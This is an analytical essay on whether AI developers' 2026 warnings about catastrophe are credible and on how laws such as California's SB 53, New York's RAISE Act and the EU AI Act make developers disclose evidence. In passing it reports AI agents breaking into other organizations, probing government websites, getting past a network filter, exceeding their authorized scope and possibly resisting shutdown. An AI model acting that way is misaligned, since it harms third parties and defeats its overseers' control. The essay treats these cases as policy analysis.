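On expert opinion, he cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In their January 2024 paper, which had 2,778 respondents, that share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question, and only about 15% of the people invited took part. Even 38% is far too high for the concern to be an invention of two companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared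 the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned of catastrophe, while LeCun is not worried.

Alexander's evidence about the leaders is just as good. He links to a 62-page debate from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and said governments should regulate it. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

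This makes it very unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, who also said that loss of control was a legitimate worry. A person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his company, or voice his fears when it is profitable to do so. The outside experts cannot confirm the new part of the warnings either, because hardly any of them have seen the unreleased models. Their agreement supports the view that AI could become catastrophic, but not that it might do so within 6 to 12 months.

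Sincere people can also be wrong: OpenAI's staff probably meant what they said about GPT-2, but they overestimated how much harm people would do with it. The false-alarm rate therefore includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate exaggeration. In the earlier example, a warning from a speaker with a false-alarm rate of 50% raised the listener's belief from 5% to only about 9%. If Alexander convinces the listener that the speaker is sincere, and the rate falls to 30%, the same warning raises that belief to about 14%. The listener then has good reason to pay more attention, but still needs to know how the developer reached its conclusion.

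### Pauses and withheld releases

Amodei called Anthropic's own measures a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. But most of the sacrifices made in late 2026 had other possible explanations, so they are weaker evidence of sincere belief.

| Action | Cost to the company | Why it might act without fearing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Lost progress | Its agents had attacked other organizations, which could sue |
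| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales from October | Customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Thieves could steal its most valuable asset |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research on future models | Perhaps a day of progress per model | The rule is cheap and brings good publicity |

In August OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents in which agents probed US government websites and one got past a network filter. The company said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Sacks had already argued that slowing down after the break-in was simply good business, because OpenAI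 could be liable for the next attack. He was partly right, but his argument also implies that the danger was real enough for a self-interested company to spend money on reducing it.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Giving up the planned October release of a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI believed its own test results. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI feared a catastrophe, since an agent that ignores limits is also a bad product. OpenAI published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2, in November, so it had not stopped developing stronger models.

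Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to check because only the company knew the original date. But it also notes that the prospectus filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A company can face lawsuits over a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Six weeks is a large loss if the leading developers are only about three months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic delayed partly to protect its model from theft, which any company would want to do.

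The 14-day rule slows Anthropic much less. If a new model makes research 10% faster, waiting 14 days to use it sets Anthropic back by little more than a day of progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set it back by about a week. Anthropic would lose more progress if new models sped up research much more than this, which is when a waiting period would matter most. Anthropic also exempts safety research from the rule and decides for itself what qualifies.

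Other actions by Anthropic fit less well with the calls to slow development. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within ten days of Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. In its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

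A company might sincerely call for a slowdown while continuing to develop AI, even though this looks hypocritical. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if everyone races, 9% if it stops alone and 4% if everyone slows down. By stopping alone, it would give up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. It might reasonably keep racing and ask for a law that binds everyone. A cynical company that wanted to burden its rivals would do the same. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company is sincere from its appeals or its continued development.

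Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow it down without a law. Google's releases suggest that two companies would not be enough. Amodei also thought that some forms of agreement between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. But each company could have published a condition under which it would stop alone, such as a result on a test conducted by METR. Such a promise would be risky for a company that didn't mean it, because outsiders would know if the company broke it.

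Coxon's resignation is a somewhat clearer signal. Forlini, citing Axios, wrote that he gave up his Anthropic shares just before the company went public, and Alexander thought they were probably worth millions of dollars. Someone who has worked at a company for four months or less usually doesn't own shares outright yet, so he may have given up an expected gain rather than money he already had. Giving that up would still be a large sacrifice for someone who expected AI companies to prosper and do no harm.

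### Whether people believe the warnings

Experiments give little support to the fear that warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

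People evidently respond to such warnings even when the only evidence they see is a headline. But Hoes and Gilardi asked people for their views just after reading, and did not ask again a month later. They also did not test whether a warning from an AI company has less effect than the same warning from an independent scientist. Their results don't show whether legislators have time for both kinds of danger.

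Older research on persuasion suggests that people are persuaded more by sources they trust, at least at first. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were practical, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. Across several topics, the trusted sources changed about 23% of opinions in the intended direction and the distrusted ones about 7%. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments and no longer connected them with the source.

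Speakers can also gain credibility by arguing against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors but a lot when he argued for stronger ones. An AI company that asks for limits on AI should benefit from the same effect. This may be why the dispute over motive matters so much to both sides. If Sacks persuades people that regulation would help Anthropic, they will no longer see its request for regulation as an argument against its own interest.

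Many Americans distrust AI companies, but they do not necessarily distrust the companies' warnings. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless may be more inclined to believe them when they say their products are dangerous. Support for slowing down also predates the 2026 appeals. In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans would support a pause in some AI research and 25% would oppose it.

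Coxon's post reached far more people than most AI warnings, though we can't tell from the number of views how many readers believed it. Forlini suggested that it spread because the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI out of control. If she is right, Coxon benefited from evidence that other people had published.

### Why there was no new federal law

President Trump rejected the warnings almost at once, and the AP reported that he called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments that courts cannot enforce. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to the Axios article in Ya Libnan.

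Lost credibility is only a small part of the explanation, because neither Trump nor Sacks had trusted warnings about AI and then stopped after too many false alarms. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office in January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. His reasons included competition with China and economic growth, to which AI was contributing heavily. Sacks was calling Anthropic's warnings exaggerated by May 2025.

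The administration could also act quickly when it took a danger seriously. In June it forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a single report of a jailbreak. It didn't have to rely on essays either, because its own testing body, CAISI, already examined some companies' models. If Sacks wanted to know what Amodei saw in the lab, the government was better placed than anyone else to find out.

In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technology investors and executives were also putting more than $100 million into political groups that opposed strict AI rules. Brockman was one of the backers. Fifteen months later, he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Legislators who had faced that campaign had some reason to wonder which of Brockman's positions to believe.

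Several members of Congress believed the warnings. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and that Casar thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. These members could not pass a law against the wishes of the president and his party, and eleven weeks with an election in the middle was a short time for Congress to act on something so contentious.

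The companies' credibility probably mattered more to undecided legislators. Sacks gave these legislators a respectable reason to do nothing when he said the companies could slow down by themselves and would earn goodwill if they did. Anthropic then delayed a model but asked for a law at the same time, and Sacks again called it regulatory capture. A longer pause without such a request would have tested whether his offer was serious.

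## Laws on what developers must show

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed AI safety laws by the end of November 2026, but Congress had not. These laws mostly require developers to describe their models' dangers and how they are addressing them. The laws followed a long argument over whether legislators should act on dangers for which the public had seen little evidence.

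### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued before anyone was hurt if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety.

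Many objections concerned evidence. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones, such as deepfakes. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of regulating their precautions beforehand. After the bill was amended, Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it, warning that models might soon help people make biological weapons, but their short letter contained no test results.

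Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The bill's supporters would have struggled to supply such an analysis, because the companies held most of the data it would need.

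Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Jennifer Chayes, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, the group argued that evidence of risk should not be limited to harms that have already happened. They wrote that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also noted that tobacco companies had known more about the dangers of smoking than the companies had told the public. They recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents.

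The experts added that evidence of weapons risks had grown since their March draft, citing in part the developers' own reports. Claims that outsiders could not fully check therefore became part of the case for making developers show more.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was much milder. Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year.

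Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

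A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then learn whether a company says it removed a passage for security or commercial reasons. But both reasons may apply to the same passage, and no outsider automatically sees the full text. The law also doesn't require a hash commitment to that text.

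The redaction rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law. METR wrote the November assessment of Anthropic, so the rule probably doesn't apply to what Anthropic removed from it.

SB 53 also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. A company could break this rule by inventing a danger as well as by hiding one. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 would easily have qualified for this exemption. A statement such as "we cannot rule it out" would also be hard to prove false. A prosecutor would have a better chance with a false statement about the past, such as a company's claim that it ran a test when it hadn't.

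The public doesn't see everything that officials receive. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the developers are complying, state officials have received some account, written by the developers themselves, of the unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November.

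Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and acknowledged that it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. Seth and Sankarapu argue that California kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. Of the seven sets of AI rules they compared, they rated SB 53 worst on whether independent verifiers had the access needed to check the claims involved.

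They also list civil penalties among the things California dropped, which is slightly unfair because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047's fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing.

### An alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long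 periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Whether the company broke the law may depend on a capability that outsiders can't measure and on an ambiguous sentence the company wrote. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53, does not appear to have brought a case over it. The law does at least make it possible to accuse a company of breaking the law by ignoring its own framework, which before 2026 would have broken only a promise.

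### Who sees the evidence elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, but gave developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check a company's public summaries against private records that readers cannot see.

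The EU's AI Act gives officials more access than any of the American state laws. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but they only have to publish shortened versions if that would help people assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can also demand documents or test a model itself.

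| Rules | Public | Only for officials or auditors | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries for new models | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; company registrations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
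| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans and test results | Incident reports; records for the annual audit | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; shortened safety reports where needed | Full safety reports; incident reports; the model itself on request | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Nothing that a court could compel | Whatever a company shows its auditor | None under the accord |

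European officials may therefore see much more than Californian officials, though the public may learn more from California's mandatory summaries. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the highest EU fine for giving the Commission misleading information would be $1.5 billion, while the highest California fine for one violation would be about $1 million.

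The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking such voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public. A company that signs the accord and lies about its controls might still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors.

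### Who must prove what to stop a model

Disclosure laws differ in what they let officials do about an alarming disclosure. The EU Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models without publishing any reasons. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would have created a separate procedure with a much heavier burden of proof.

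Under the draft, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the government would have to take these steps:

1. The commerce secretary personally approves a detailed case that a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, explaining how and when the harm could happen.
2. The secretary shows that nothing less restrictive would prevent it.
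3. A federal court in Washington decides every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It must consider the harm that a stop order would do to the developer, users and the public.
4. If the court grants the order, it lasts 45 days. To renew it, the government must prove the whole case again.

To keep a model offline for a year, the government would have to win nine times. If it had a 90% chance each time and the results were independent, its chance of winning all nine would be about 39%. The true chance would be higher, because the evidence would be much the same each time.

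A short first order is sensible, since people can learn a lot about a model in 45 days. But the draft would have left the burden on the government even after that order expired. A court could instead require the developer to show then that it has fixed the problem or that there never was one. The developer has the model and the test results, so it can prove its case more easily than the government can.

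The usual standard of proof in American civil courts is that a claim is more likely true than not. In the example of the 1,000 models, the listener's 32% confidence could justify a precaution but would not prove that the danger was real. Under the draft, the government had to prove a risk, which is easier than proving the danger itself, because a judge could be convinced that a 32% risk exists. But the risk also had to be "present or impending", and Wiblin couldn't tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify.

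Independent evaluators would have supplied much of the government's evidence. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, they would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, and developers could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the draft set no licensing standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, officials would have had to prove their case with evidence from evaluators who had a reason not to look hard.

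### Anthropic's account and its critics

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June policy proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He thought a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

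After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. Under the draft, a judge would at least have seen the government's reasons. But Cimino also said the bill would not replace export controls, so it would have given Anthropic little protection against another Commerce Department order like the one in June. The bill would also have made the new procedure hard to use.

Cimino noted that the draft's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law. That law, SB 53, does use those numbers, but to decide which risks a company must assess and describe, not when the state may stop a model. The draft also covered fewer dangers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the draft's dangers as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping control, whereas SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mother Jones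 objected in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that the draft would let the government do nothing about AI-powered fraud or a model likely to kill only a few people.

thezvi complained that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything under the draft's thresholds. It would probably not have justified a stop order, but Cimino said the draft required developers to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which is what happened there.

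The most serious complaints were about the draft's effect on state law. It would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued in a post quoted by thezvi that the draft was weaker than the framework and so did not meet Anthropic's own condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. It might, for example, have stopped state courts from halting a dangerous model, though Wiblin noticed that a drafting mistake left that clause without effect. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order of this kind, which would stop further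 testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers had. But he considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would let officials write detailed rules and give them a stronger emergency shutdown power. Bullock conceded that someone who cared about safety might still want to limit those powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked.

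*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's section on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, where he said he wants officials to be able to block training or release when a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). Under such a rule, officials would need to show only that a model had fallen short of a standard, not that a catastrophe was imminent.

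Other proposals put the burden on the developer from the start. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release and hand over code and training data on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a company cannot justify the assumptions behind its safety tests, though this could stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

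Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### What a share prospectus adds

A company selling shares to the public also has to tell investors about risks, and the penalties for getting it wrong are heavier. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or misleads by leaving out a fact. They usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated properly.

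Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100, and the price falls to $70 when investors learn that a statement was false. The investors can claim up to $30 a share, or $3 billion in total, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall. An investor who sues over an essay, by contrast, usually has to prove that the author lied or was reckless and that the statement affected a purchase or sale. Forecasts also get less protection in an initial public offering, because the federal safe harbour for listed companies' forward-looking statements doesn't cover it.

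Anthropic's registration statement devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee they will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

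Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. This length is weak evidence of how large the risks are, because the law mainly punishes companies that make their prospects look better than they are. An exaggerated risk tends to lower the share price, so buyers lose nothing when the risk turns out to be harmless.

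Statements about past events are better evidence. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic repeated its account of the Chinese espionage campaign in its prospectus. Outsiders still can't check the account, but a mistake there could be very expensive for the company. Claims that a model is powerful are also more credible in a prospectus, because exaggerating them could raise the share price and lead to lawsuits.

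thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and complained that the filing treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Investors reading it could get a calmer impression than readers of Amodei's essays. Anthropic's lawyers may simply have preferred the usual language of prospectuses, but a company that tells the public one thing and investors another gives both groups a reason to ask which it believes.

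### Whether evidence should come first

Newsom's veto raised the question of whether legislators should wait for good evidence of danger before they restrict AI, or whether waiting favours the companies that hold the evidence. SB 53 did not settle that question.

The case for waiting for evidence before regulating is strong when a mistaken rule would be hard to undo. Legislators writing a law about language models in 2019 would probably have aimed it at the misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2, but much of the misuse that followed took a different form. Even a well-meant threshold can go out of date, as Newsom's point about small models illustrates, because a developer may later get the same ability from far less computing. Strict early rules also burden companies whose products may turn out to be harmless.

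In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell counter that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did with tobacco, and that companies influence which risks researchers study. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document tests, report incidents and let outsiders examine models. Supporters of evidence-based policy, including Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, largely accept such rules. The two sides disagree more about what legislators should do before the evidence arrives.

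A calculation shows why it matters who holds the evidence. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a technology will do $10 billion of harm, and a precaution that would prevent it costs $2 billion. Taking the precaution now costs more than the expected harm of $1.5 billion. Now suppose that legislators can wait a year and learn whether the danger is real, and that a real danger would do $1 billion of its harm during that year. They would then pay for the precaution only if they needed it, and the expected cost, including that harm, would fall to $450 million.

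If developers keep the evidence private, legislators who wait the year risk $1 billion in harm and learn nothing. Waiting also gains nothing if all the harm could happen within that year. The argument for waiting for evidence is therefore much stronger where a law requires developers to disclose it and the danger would build up slowly enough for people to react.

SB 53 only partly meets the first condition, because developers write their own frameworks and so largely decide what to assess. A company that tests less has less to disclose and fewer alarming results to explain. The annual audits in Illinois may help, but a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Legislators could remove much of the advantage of testing less by specifying a minimum set of tests and requiring developers to report the results to officials, even when the results would be dangerous to publish.
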